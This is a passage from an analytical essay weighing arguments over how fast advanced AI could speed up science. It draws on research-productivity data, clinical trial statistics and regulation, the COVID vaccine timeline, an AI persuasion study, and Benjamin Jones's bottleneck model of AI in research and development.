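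Self-play can also leave gaps. KataGo, a Go program that learned in a similar way and plays better than any human, misjudged certain encircled groups of stones. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned how to exploit this and beat it in 14 games out of 15. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that machines can exceed human ability, but it gives little reason to think they could learn about the physical world as fast as it learned Go.

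Pooling their thinking greatly helped the crowd in Kasparov's 1999 game against the World, which Yudkowsky uses to argue that crowds think badly. More than 50,000 people took part, choosing their moves by vote over four months. Kasparov won after 62 moves but said that he had never put so much effort into any other game, and almost none of his opponents could have given him that much trouble alone. Crivello gives a more extreme case, in which 1.2 million people jointly controlled one game of Pokémon and took 394 hours to finish what a child can finish in about 25. Both crowds had to agree on one move at a time, whereas scientists can mostly split up and work on different problems.

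### Whether progress is linear

Chollet explained steps 4 and 5 most fully in an interview clip, the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He imagined a device that measures its own acceleration and responds by accelerating harder. It wouldn't reach infinite speed because air resistance grows with speed, and without air some other limit would take over. He said science meets the same kind of friction because researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, spend more time keeping up with one another, and need more expensive equipment now that others have done the easy experiments. He called this an intuition rather than a proof.

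His evidence was a survey that Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen published in 2018, in which scientists compared pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and said which was more important. Physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s highest and later ones no better on average, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. In chemistry and medicine the ratings rose slightly. But the prize committees honour about the same number of discoveries every decade, however many are made, so the survey could show whether the best discoveries were getting more important but not whether there were more of them.

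Yudkowsky thinks that a look at world GDP is enough to refute the claim of linear progress. Angus Maddison, an economic historian, estimated that world output grew about 165-fold, from $250 billion in 1500 to $41 trillion in 2003, in 1990 dollars. Population rose about 14-fold over the same period and output per person about 11.5-fold, so population growth accounts for a little more than half of the increase in output, measured in doublings.

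Some of the rest came from more machines and buildings per worker, though perhaps not much. The economist Robert Solow found in 1957 that extra capital explained only about an eighth of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. He attributed the remainder to technical change, a category that covers everything he couldn't measure. So Yudkowsky is right that output hasn't grown linearly, but GDP is a poor measure of scientific progress because it can rise when more people adopt an old discovery.

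The two sides are also partly measuring progress on different scales. If engineers double the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the number of transistors grows exponentially, while the number of doublings grows linearly, by five a decade. Chollet refers to the significance of the problems solved but never specifies a unit of progress, so his claim is hard to refute or apply. Linear growth in doublings would still be fast enough to transform the world, so it would not be a reason to dismiss an intelligence explosion as unimportant.

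Yudkowsky broadly concedes that physics, mathematics and medicine have not been speeding up recently. He blames this on human bureaucracies, which he thinks a single unified AI would avoid, but he gives no evidence for that in his reply.

Barak takes a position between theirs. He thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, quantum physics helps to build computers, and computers help physicists. He also accepts that a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. But he expects the acceleration to come from steadily better tools, not from simulated geniuses.

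Chollet doesn't conclude that AI is useless to science. He said on the AI Podcast that people can speed up any problem-solving process. In January 2025 he announced Ndea, a company that is to become a "factory for rapid scientific advancement", according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis*. A company's pitch is not a considered forecast, and one large speed-up that later levels off would be consistent with most of what he wrote, though not with his claim that better brains make no qualitative difference.

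### Why research takes more people than it used to

Economists have measured part of what Chollet calls friction. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared the growth of a technology with the research effort behind it. They measured effort as the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, took more than 18 times as many effective researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, an increase of nearly 7% a year. Across the American economy, they found that the growth produced by each researcher halves roughly every 13 years.

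This is the strongest evidence for Chollet's fourth and fifth steps. Chip designers had better computers every decade, and computers are among the most useful tools for designing chips, so the feedback loop was real. But it would still have slowed down without a growing workforce.

A proponent can accept these results. The number of researchers grew by about 7% a year because companies can't hire, train and pay people much faster than that for decades. If AI systems did the research, their number could grow as fast as companies could build data centres, and the workforce might double in one year instead of ten. The results show that new ideas take more and more research, but they don't cover a case where the supply of thinking grows ten times faster than it ever has.

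What Bloom and his colleagues found has at least two possible explanations, and which one is right matters for AI. People may have picked the easiest ideas first, in which case a machine would face the same harder ideas, though it might find them less hard. Or the researchers may have changed.

Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 37–53% as research employment grew and drew in people who would once have done other work. They attribute much of the decline in research productivity to this fall. If average ability fell as much among chip designers, an 18-fold increase in their number would be an 8- to 11-fold increase in total ability, which would still need explaining. Nobody can observe research ability directly, so the estimate depends on a model of who chooses to become a researcher.

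Their result favours the proponents because, if it holds, ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than the raw numbers suggest, and able people are the scarce input. It also suggests that a large number of mediocre AI researchers would achieve less than hoped. In a May 2024 remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet similarly said that research has no shortage of papers, and that using language models to generate a hundred times more weak ones would slow it down.

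A third explanation, from Benjamin Jones, is the burden of knowledge, meaning that each generation has to learn more than the last to reach the frontier of its field. In a 2009 paper he found that American inventors were getting their first patents at a later age, working in larger teams and switching fields less often. In separate work on Nobel winners and great inventors, he found that those at the end of the twentieth century were about eight years older when they began producing major ideas than those at its beginning, and did not make up for the late start by staying productive longer.

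The late start alone can't account for much. If great scientists used to begin at 23 and now begin at 31, and all of them stop at 60, a productive career has shrunk from 37 years to 29. Restoring those eight years would raise output by a little over a quarter, which is small next to a factor of 18. Specialisation probably has a larger effect, though nobody has a good estimate of it. Nobody in 1948 connected McKellar's measurements of interstellar molecules with the background radiation Alpher and Herman predicted, and each new speciality makes it easier to miss such connections.

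Jones's explanation gives the clearest reason of the three to expect AI to help. Yudkowsky observes that every human has to start from scratch, because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another. An AI system would still need the learning time that holds back human research, but once it had learned a subject, every copy would know it. Such a system would also not need to specialize in one field.

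Reading the literature does not supply knowledge that nobody has written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, from a design that Canadian researchers had published. No team succeeded using published information alone. The successful teams had all talked to or visited someone with a working laser, and some teams failed even after doing so, often without knowing which detail they had got wrong. An AI that had read every paper on the laser would have been in the same position as the teams that relied on published information. Once one copy had learned how to build the laser, though, it could pass that knowledge on to all the others, whereas the physicists had to talk to or visit one another.

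## Clinical trials, regulation and cost in medicine

Medicine is the sceptics' strongest example, because slow biology, high costs and legal rules all delay the same project. Nobody can be sure that a new drug works until patients have taken it, whereas physicists can tell in the laboratory whether a laser works. Companies also generally can't sell a drug until a regulator approves it.

Teslo argues this most directly in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (July 2026). When an employee of an AI company asked why she bothers with clinical trial policy, she answered that in the age of AI, regulation and slow trials will hold medicine back more than ever, and that spending billions on faster laboratory research won't change that. She compared medicine to housing, which costs more than ever although builders have known for decades how to make better homes. She writes that trials take about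 seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. She also cites the falling number of drugs per research dollar, a struggling cancer company, a gene-editing treatment made for one baby, and the rise of Chinese biotechnology.

### How well the examples hold up

The figure of a billion dollars is reasonable if it includes the drugs that failed. Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the median cost of bringing a drug to market was $985 million and the mean was $1.3 billion, counting failures and laboratory work as well as trials. Teslo's earlier article noted that only about a tenth of the drugs that enter trials succeed, so much of the money goes on drugs that never reach patients. If half succeeded, a company would pay for two drugs to get one approved instead of ten. The saving would be smaller in practice because many failures happen in the cheaper early trials.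 But choosing better drugs to test would lower the cost per approved drug even if trials became no faster.

In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues gave the fall in new drugs per research dollar the name Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. They calculated that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold, even though chemists and biologists had far better tools by the end of that period. They blamed more cautious regulators, but also companies that spent too freely on projects and relied too much on brute-force screening. They added that a new drug has to improve on all the old ones, many of which are now cheap. Better judgement might have avoided some of the causes other than regulation.

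The decline seems to have levelled off since about 2010, as Teslo acknowledges in the caption to her chart. She mentions two causes. Genetics and other advances have made it easier to predict which drugs will work in people, and companies have moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often accept less evidence because patients have few alternatives. The first cause supports the proponents' argument and the second supports Teslo's, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

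In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled the search for drugs and found that slightly improving how well laboratory tests predict results in patients can help as much as screening ten times as many compounds. Teslo argues that intelligence would not be enough to make this improvement, because better predictions need data from humans, which only trials can supply.

Her account of the cancer company Adaptimmune is partly wrong. She writes that it brought two transformative therapies to market and is still fighting to survive because of their development costs. It had one approved medicine, Tecelra, when it agreed in July 2025 to sell that and two late-stage candidates for up to $85 million, according to BioPharma Dive. OncologyPipeline's *Adaptimmune admits defeat* shows that the company had not applied for approval of the second therapy, and that Tecelra's first-quarter 2025 sales were only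 $4 million. At a list price of $727,000, that is five or six patients.

Tecelra treats synovial sarcoma, a cancer that only about 700 to 1,300 Americans develop each year, and it suits only some of them. Its new owner, US WorldMeds (2026), won full approval in June 2026 with an uncontrolled study of 137 patients. Tumours shrank substantially in 43.8% of patients. Half of those responses lasted less than about five months, though nearly a third lasted two years or more. Adaptimmune's development costs were large, but the small market and the modest benefit probably explain as much of its trouble as the trials do.

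The case of KJ Muldoon, a baby born in August 2024 with a rare disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, is a better example. Doctors and scientists in Philadelphia designed a gene editor for his particular mutation and gave him the first dose when he was about six months old. The US Food and Drug Administration took only a week to authorise it. After treatment he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, though his doctors did not call it a cure. According to Teslo, the scientists have everything they need to treat the next child except a way to pay for manufacturing, which is expensive partly because of regulation.

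Much of the treatment could stay the same for another child, with a new guide molecule to direct the editor to a different mutation. The cost therefore depends heavily on whether regulators treat each version as a new drug that needs its own testing or as a variation on a known one. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed an easier route for such treatments. A more intelligent scientist might find a cheaper way to make these treatments, but could not decide how much testing the law requires.

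Teslo calls China a natural experiment. She writes that Chinese companies now account for more than half of the licensing deals signed by big Western drug companies, up from none a decade ago. Asimov Press' *China’s Clinical Trial Boom* quotes the view that China's regulatory reforms made it faster and cheaper to test drugs in people. Since 2018, companies have been able to start a trial if the regulator doesn't object within 60 working days. BioCentury's *Speed of China’s early clinical trials raises bar for Western biotechs* (2025) names faster recruitment as the biggest factor in the speed of trials, and recruitment depends on large hospitals with many patients as well as on rules.

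China's rise is hard to attribute to any one cause, because investment also grew and many scientists trained abroad came home in the same years. The Washington Post reports that FDA officials have raised concerns about possible data manipulation in Chinese trials. Still, China's rise is good evidence that medicine can speed up a lot without any increase in intelligence, though it is much weaker evidence that more intelligence would add little.

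### Whether better drugs would shorten trials

Amodei agrees that bureaucracy slows trials, but he thinks much of the delay comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. He argues that when a drug works very well, a smaller trial can prove it and the regulator's decision is easier.

The mathematics of trials supports him. Suppose a trial compares two groups of equal size, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of patients who do well without and with the drug. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

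n = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 10.5 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one when the drug does nothing. Because the difference is squared, a drug with half the effect needs a trial roughly four times as large.

Tregzi, a cell therapy for people having transplants for blood cancer, is a recent example of a treatment with a large effect. It is meant to prevent chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's cells attack the patient's body. The FDA (2026), which approved Tregzi in July, reports that 78% of patients who received it were alive and free of the more serious forms of the disease after a year, compared with 38.4% of those who had a standard transplant. The table gives the number of patients needed to detect that effect and three others. The second row covers a hypothetical weaker drug for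 the same patients, and the last two assume that 2% of untreated people with osteoporosis break a particular bone within three years.

| Treatment | Outcome without it | Outcome with it | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect as large as Tregzi's | 38.4% do well | 78% do well | 56 |
| Weaker transplant drug | 38.4% do well | 43.4% do well | about 4,050 |
| Good osteoporosis drug | 2% have a fracture | 1.2% have a fracture | about 10,300 |
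| Perfect osteoporosis drug | 2% have a fracture | none have a fracture | about 1,030 |

If hospitals recruited 20 patients a month and followed each for a year, the trial of 56 would take about 15 months and the trial of 4,050 nearly 18 years. Companies shorten large trials by paying more hospitals to take part. The actual Tregzi trial had 187 patients, presumably because its designers could not count on such a large effect.

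Teslo replied in her earlier article that a drug likely to succeed can still need a slow trial, as in osteoporosis. A test in rats predicts the results in people so well that 83.7% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage trials. Fractures are rare, so companies must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

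The table partly supports each of them. A perfect drug would cut the osteoporosis trial to a tenth of its size, which would save most of the money. But a thousand people would still have to take the drug for three years, because the trial measures fractures over that period.

A small trial can also miss side effects, even when the drug's benefit is large. If 28 patients take a drug and none of them has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in ten. Regulators would probably accept that risk in a drug for a deadly cancer, but not in a pill that healthy people take for decades.

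The usual way to avoid a long wait for trial results is to measure a surrogate endpoint, a substitute that changes sooner, such as bone density instead of fractures. Teslo wants regulators to accept more of them and cites a 2015 study of cancer research. Blood cancers, for which the FDA usually accepts quick surrogates, attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours, and the study estimated that each year cut from the time to market would raise investment by 7 to 23%.

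But a surrogate has to track what patients care about. In a 1990 trial, fluoride raised the density of women's spines by about a third without significantly reducing spinal fractures, and the women who took it had more fractures elsewhere. HDL cholesterol misled drug companies in the same way. An AI that understood the biology better could pick better surrogates, though researchers would still have to check at least the first few against fractures or heart attacks.

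Long trials delay new drugs but don't necessarily limit how many arrive each year. If ten times as many drugs entered seven-year trials in 2030, ten times as many could finish in 2037. Amodei relies on this when he writes that a delay of about a year per drug, with many drugs in trials at once, fits his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. The forecast is much harder to meet if each new drug depends on how the last one did in patients, because seven-year trials allow only one full round in a decade. Running many trials at once also requires enough patients. A trial of 4,050 people with synovial sarcoma would have to enroll every new American patient for at least three years.

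### The COVID-19 vaccines

Both sides can claim the mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making a protein from the virus. The dates for the vaccine made by Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) show where the time went:

| Date | Step | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the NIH settle the design | 2 |
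| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | The final-stage trial starts | 198 |
| 16 November | Moderna announces the first results | 310 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use | 342 |

The vaccine is one of the clearest examples in medicine of the bottleneck argument. Its design took less than 1% of the total time, so designing it instantly would have saved only two days.

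The design was quick because scientists had already done the hard part. They had studied the spike, the protein coronaviruses use to enter cells, after the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 and after the related MERS virus appeared in 2012. In 2017 a team that included NIH scientists showed that changing two amino acids in the MERS spike kept it in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, the shape the immune system needs to learn to recognize. Moderna and the NIH made the same change to the new virus's spike. The vaccine also used chemically modified mRNA, which Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had described in 2005. Amodei points out that a lack of support delayed this kind of work for years, so with more good scientists, or better judges of science, it might well have been ready earlier.

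After the design, most of the speed came from money and rules. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. In 2020 companies overlapped stages that usually follow one another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked. The vaccines' large effect also helped, which is consistent with Amodei's argument. The trial of the similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech needed only 170 cases of illness to show 95% protection, because 162 of them were among volunteers who had received a placebo. But those cases appeared quickly because the virus was spreading fast, which was outside the vaccine designers' control.

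Amodei thinks the COVID vaccines should arguably have taken about two months instead of nine. Counting from the first injection, two months would have ended in mid-May 2020, when Moderna had antibody results from a few of its first volunteers but no evidence that the vaccine prevented illness. Approving it then would have been right in hindsight. The German company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine that produced antibodies in early trials, but its large trial in 2021 found only 48% protection. A regulator who accepted antibody results as sufficient evidence would probably have approved both.

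Researchers could have tested COVID-19 vaccines faster by vaccinating volunteers and then deliberately infecting them, which would have given results in weeks. Britain began the first study to deliberately infect volunteers with the COVID-19 virus in early 2021, but it did not test a vaccine. Ethical caution was the main obstacle to doing this earlier, and people could have chosen differently.

### Limits set by biology and limits set by rules

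Even without regulators, a company testing whether its drug works would have to wait for bones to break or immunity to develop. Greater intelligence cannot eliminate these waits, though it can sometimes help researchers find a quicker measurement. Other delays come from laws or agency requirements, which people can change. Australia, for example, lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator. Teslo reports, from informal interviews with industry leaders, that this gets drugs into patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

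It isn't always clear which kind of limit is delaying a drug. In September 2025 uniQure announced that its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, had slowed the disease by 75% over three years. BioSpace's *UniQure snags May Day decision date for Huntington’s gene therapy* reports that in November the FDA withdrew its earlier guidance that such data would be enough for an application. The agency reversed itself again in the spring of 2026 and has since accepted the application, with a decision due by 1 May 2027.

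Those reversals delayed the company by much of a year. However, the disease progresses so slowly that the trial needed three years to show an effect, and in September 2026 the four-year results were weaker than analysts expected. That makes the FDA's caution easier to understand. The follow-up trial will enrol about 200 patients and measure them over three years. A more intelligent company would face the same wait unless it found an earlier sign that predicted how patients would do.

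Regulators already relax the rules where the effect is large and patients have few options. In March 2026 the FDA approved Kresladi, a gene therapy for a rare immune disorder that often kills children before they are ten. Technology Networks' *FDA Approves Gene Therapy for Life-Threatening Immune Disorder* reports that the evidence was a single study without a control group, which measured the missing protein on patients' blood cells instead of survival. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that approval rules date from an era of "drugs that barely work", and that a flood of better drugs would overwhelm the system unless it changed. He also expects money to get good drugs through the system in rich countries, because regulators find it hard to block something clearly better that many people want to buy. That may be true of a cure for a common cancer, but a treatment for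 one child has no such market.

### Whether persuasion could change the rules

The man at Teslo's dinner told her that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and already beat professional debaters on some tests, which implies that it could overcome the political obstacles by persuading people. He was right about the debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, usually for about a quarter of an hour, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000, moved people by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

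In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

A regulator deciding on a drug is in a very different position from the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The AI's advantage there seems to have come from volume, since it wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When it was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. FDA reviewers have months to examine the trial data, and checking claims is their job.

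The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might sustain the effects, but the researchers haven't tested that. They also caution that their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and that a £1 gift is a small decision.

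Changing a rule takes much longer than one conversation. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get the FDA to accept bone density as a measure in osteoporosis trials. She blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process. An AI could perhaps help with all of these, but mostly by organising data and drafting applications. Persuasion is less effective where a change threatens someone's interests. Homeowners who block new housing may understand the case for it and still want to keep their view, and they could use the same AI to argue against it.

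## A model of how much extra intelligence speeds research

Amodei asked how much being smarter helps with a task, and on what timescale. In 2024 he answered with a list of things that hold research back even when intelligence is plentiful, and a forecast for biology. A year later Benjamin Jones turned the question into a formula, which makes it easier to see which facts the disagreement depends on.

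### Amodei's five limits

Amodei rejects two extreme views. One is that superior intelligence would solve nearly every problem within seconds or days, which he thinks ignores the time needed to build hardware and run experiments. The other is that data and social factors already set the pace so completely that better minds would add very little. He lists five things that limit intelligence or that it needs alongside it:

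1. The speed of the outside world. Amodei includes the slow cells and animals that Kelly wrote about, but also hardware, existing software and communication with people.
2. The need for data. Like Kelly, Amodei takes particle physics as his example, but he adds that superintelligent physicists might get a bigger collider built sooner.
3. Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days.
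4. Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and an AI with good values would respect many of these limits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Sceptics could accept most of this list, but Amodei disagrees with them about how much these constraints will matter later. He expects them to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he thinks it can be used to find ways round them over time, though never completely. A better scientist might develop a test on cultured cells that replaces an experiment on live animals, or improve the clinical trial system. So the marginal return to intelligence could be low in the first year and high in the tenth.

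Dario Amodei bases his forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years on the few major discoveries that he thinks drive the field. He estimates that perhaps one happens each year and that together they account for arguably more than half of all progress in biology. He guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as often, partly because most of them don't depend on one another and many teams could work on them at once.

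Even if Amodei is right that major discoveries could come ten times as often, his forecast of tenfold faster progress also depends on his claim that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from them. If major discoveries account for only half of progress and the other half continues at its present pace, biology moves 5.5 times faster when the two halves add up. If progress needs both halves in fixed proportions, it doesn't speed up until the slower half does. Amodei's claim is fairly plausible for laboratory work, which new tools change quickly, but less so for the trials and manufacturing that come afterwards.

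He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both can amount to a hundredfold speed-up, but a three-year chain of experiments fits into a decade and not into one year.

### The objection that he underrates superintelligence

Some proponents think Amodei's forecast is far too slow. He describes a very large, very fast population of AI systems somewhat smarter than Nobel Prize winners, and the forecast covers the decade after they appear. Those systems could also do AI research, and proponents see no reason for progress to stop near the level of the best humans. They expect much smarter systems to build robots, new kinds of laboratory equipment and vastly more computing power. They also doubt that anyone could be confident a limit has no way around it, because these systems would put far more thought into finding a way than humanity has ever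 put into anything.

Amodei mentions this possibility in a footnote, but he expects the other limits to stop the extra intelligence from mattering much. So he needs to show that those limits are tight, and he has better evidence for some than for others. Intelligence can't make a mouse age faster, but it could well reduce how many mice researchers have to wait for, and he doesn't estimate by how much.

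Proponents often leave out the time it takes to get around a limit. Robots that run ten times as many experiments would help a great deal, but somebody first has to build the factories that make them. Amodei's essay explicitly describes a future in which everything goes right, and he writes that its pace is probably near the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. His forecast may therefore understate how fast he thinks science could go if nobody cared about the turbulence.

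### Jones's model

One way to address the objection is to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligence is unlimited and ask what would still hold research back. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) does this with a four-part model.

The first is a list of the many tasks that make up research, such as choosing a question, writing code, running a centrifuge and analysing the results. Each task has some output r.

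The second is a rule for combining the outputs. Progress is proportional to a kind of average,

average = (mean of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where θ, the Greek letter theta, is the bottleneck parameter. If θ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As θ falls, the average depends more and more on the tasks that go worst. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and a machine raises one of them to 100. The ordinary average rises to 50.5. With θ = −1, which is the harmonic average, it rises only to 1.98, and it can never reach 2 however good the machine becomes. If θ is extremely negative, the average stays at 1, because only the worst task counts.

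Next, Jones divides the tasks between people and machines. He assumes that people can do any of them and that machines can do some fraction, called the automation share. "Machines" covers AI, microscopes, telescopes and anything else that researchers buy instead of labour. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if it gets more output per dollar from the machine than from a person.

Finally, the laboratory spreads a fixed budget across tasks to make the fastest progress. The share of the budget that goes to machines is s. In American and international statistics, staff costs are about two-thirds of research spending, so Jones usually sets s to 1/3.

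Now suppose that the machines become λ times more productive at the tasks they already do. Progress speeds up by a factor of

η = (1 − s(1 − λ^(−b)))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

With θ = −1, b is 1/2 and the outer exponent is −2. If the machines become ten times better, λ^(−1/2) is 0.316, the expression in the outer brackets is 0.772, and progress is about 1.7 times as fast. Machines 100 times better make it 2.0 times as fast, and infinitely good machines make it (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25, times as fast.

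Infinitely good machines make progress only 2.25 times as fast, the product of two gains of 1.5 times each. First, the machine tasks no longer hold anything back, which would speed up progress by 1.5 times even if the laboratory kept the same staff. Second, the laboratory no longer needs to spend a third of its budget on machines, so it can hire 50% more people for the tasks that only people do.

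The 2.25 figure is a high estimate of AI's effect, because much of the money not spent on staff goes on buildings, materials and instruments that a smarter computer doesn't improve. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the maximum falls to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

Jones points out that productivity growth of about 1.8% a year transformed standards of living after 1870. Growth 1.44 times as fast would be 2.6% a year. Over 150 years, that would make people about 50 times richer, compared with about 15 times at 1.8%. So the gain could be small by the standards of an intelligence explosion and still be one of the largest in economic history.

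### When AI takes over what people do

All of these limits come from the tasks that people still do. If infinitely good AI takes over some of those as well, the limit becomes

(ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b)

where ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that remain with people. If AI takes over 90% of them, ρ is 0.1, and with s = 1/3 and θ = −1 progress goes 15², or 225, times faster.

The table gives the results of Jones's formula for different amounts of automation. The calculations use the assumption from his example that machines do half of all research tasks at the start.

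| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times better | Machines 100 times better | Machines infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times faster | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

Automating more tasks (moving down the table) speeds research much more than improving the machines (moving across it). With no further automation, infinitely better machines add very little over machines that are ten times better. Automating half of the human tasks with machines that are ten times better speeds research more than automating a quarter of them with infinitely good machines.

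Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, roughly the change in economic growth that came with the Industrial Revolution. With θ = −1, this requires AI to take over at least about half of the tasks that people now do. At 60%, the machines would have to be about 100 times better, and at 80% only about ten times. Jones applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Millions of cheap geniuses count as a very high λ, since the formula treats cheaper thinking the same as better thinking. But they don't produce a tenfold acceleration in a field if more than half of its human tasks can't be done on a computer.

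### How strong the bottlenecks are

The results depend heavily on θ. The next table shows how much faster progress would go if AI took over no new tasks and s stayed at 1/3.

| θ | Machines 10 times better | Machines 100 times better | Machines infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.6 times faster | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| −1/2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| −1/4 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 7.6 |

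At θ = −1/2 the limit rises from 2.25 to about 3.4, and the share of human tasks that must be automated for a tenfold speed-up falls from about half to about 30%. But the first column barely changes. If a field's machines became ten times better, the field would speed up by between 1.6 and 1.9 times, depending on the row. Other changes in the field could easily hide a difference that small, so an observer would have great difficulty telling which row applied. The rows separate only after improvements that nobody has yet observed.

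The best estimate of θ in research comes from data on human teams. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones published it in 2019, using 24 million research articles and 3.9 million American patents. They compared how often each person's work was cited when they worked alone and with different partners. They found a negative θ in every one of hundreds of fields, with a median near −1, which means a team's results tend to be closer to what its weaker members usually achieve. If one scientist's papers typically receive 10 citations and another's 100, the ordinary average is 55, but the harmonic average, which corresponds to θ = −1, is about 18. Teams also have a general advantage over people who work alone, which raises their results above this average.

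This is good evidence that partners can't easily make up for each other's weaknesses. It is less clear that the same number describes centrifuges and language models. An eminent scientist may give little time to a paper written with a beginner, so its low citations would reflect who did the work rather than how tasks combine. The differences between scientists are also tiny compared with the improvements in the right-hand columns of the tables. Jones says the same analytic principles apply to machines, but θ could still differ for them, or could change as machines improve.

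He also argues from experience. Inverting the matrix for one large regression (a standard way of estimating how one quantity varies with others) would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. Computers have made something economists do constantly several million times faster, but economics has not sped up nearly that much.

The argument shows that θ isn't positive. Suppose that economists spent 2% of their budget on calculation before computers. If θ were 1/2, a millionfold improvement in calculation would have made economics about 20,000 times faster. But it doesn't show how negative θ is. With the same 2%, infinitely fast calculation would speed economics up by 4% if θ is −1 and by 11% if it is −1/4, and nobody measures progress in economics well enough to tell these apart. Jones gives microscopes, telescopes and AlphaFold as further examples of enormous improvements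 in one part of research that did not bring enormous progress overall, but these don't show how negative θ is either.

Economists don't agree on how to combine the parts of research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, split it into generating questions, generating ideas, designing, and testing. In their model the productivities of these stages multiply, so making any one stage 100 times more productive makes the whole 100 times more productive. Jones's average does the same at θ = 0, where no finite limit exists. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl do not predict explosive growth, partly because they expect scientists' judgement to remain indispensable over the next ten years or so. They also remark that explosive growth is trivial to produce in models of this type, and for that reason they restrict their own model to steady growth, so it can't show whether an explosion is possible.

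### What the model leaves out

Jones treats wages and machine prices as fixed because research is only about 3% of the economy. That is reasonable for a single laboratory, which can hire more people without affecting what scientists earn, but less reasonable for science as a whole, because researchers are scarce and take years to train. If the number of researchers can't grow, every finite limit in the right-hand column of the automation table falls by a third, so 2.25 becomes 1.5 and 225 becomes 150, but the pattern stays the same. Jones also assumes that people are equally good at every task, so they can move freely to whatever tasks remain. In practice, a statistician whose job AI has taken over can't immediately start running an electron microscope.

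The model's treatment of time is a bigger problem. It divides up money, and a budget ten times as large immediately makes progress ten times as fast. Waiting for fractures in an osteoporosis trial costs money, but money is not what makes the wait long. Jones's numbers will be too high for fields that must wait for results before taking the next step, even if their spending is measured carefully. They will be more accurate where laboratories can run many independent projects and the wait only delays the first results.

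The formulas also describe only the initial jump. Jones includes a term for whether progress makes further progress easier or harder, and he cites evidence from Bloom and his colleagues that it gets harder for things that grow exponentially, such as the number of transistors on a chip. The speed-up would then fade as the easier discoveries ran out. If research budgets kept growing at their old rate, the field would eventually return to about its old growth rate, though at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. An intelligence explosion requires a continuing source of faster progress, such as AI that keeps improving. Tom Davidson, a proponent, has used a similar formula to study whether AI research could provide one.

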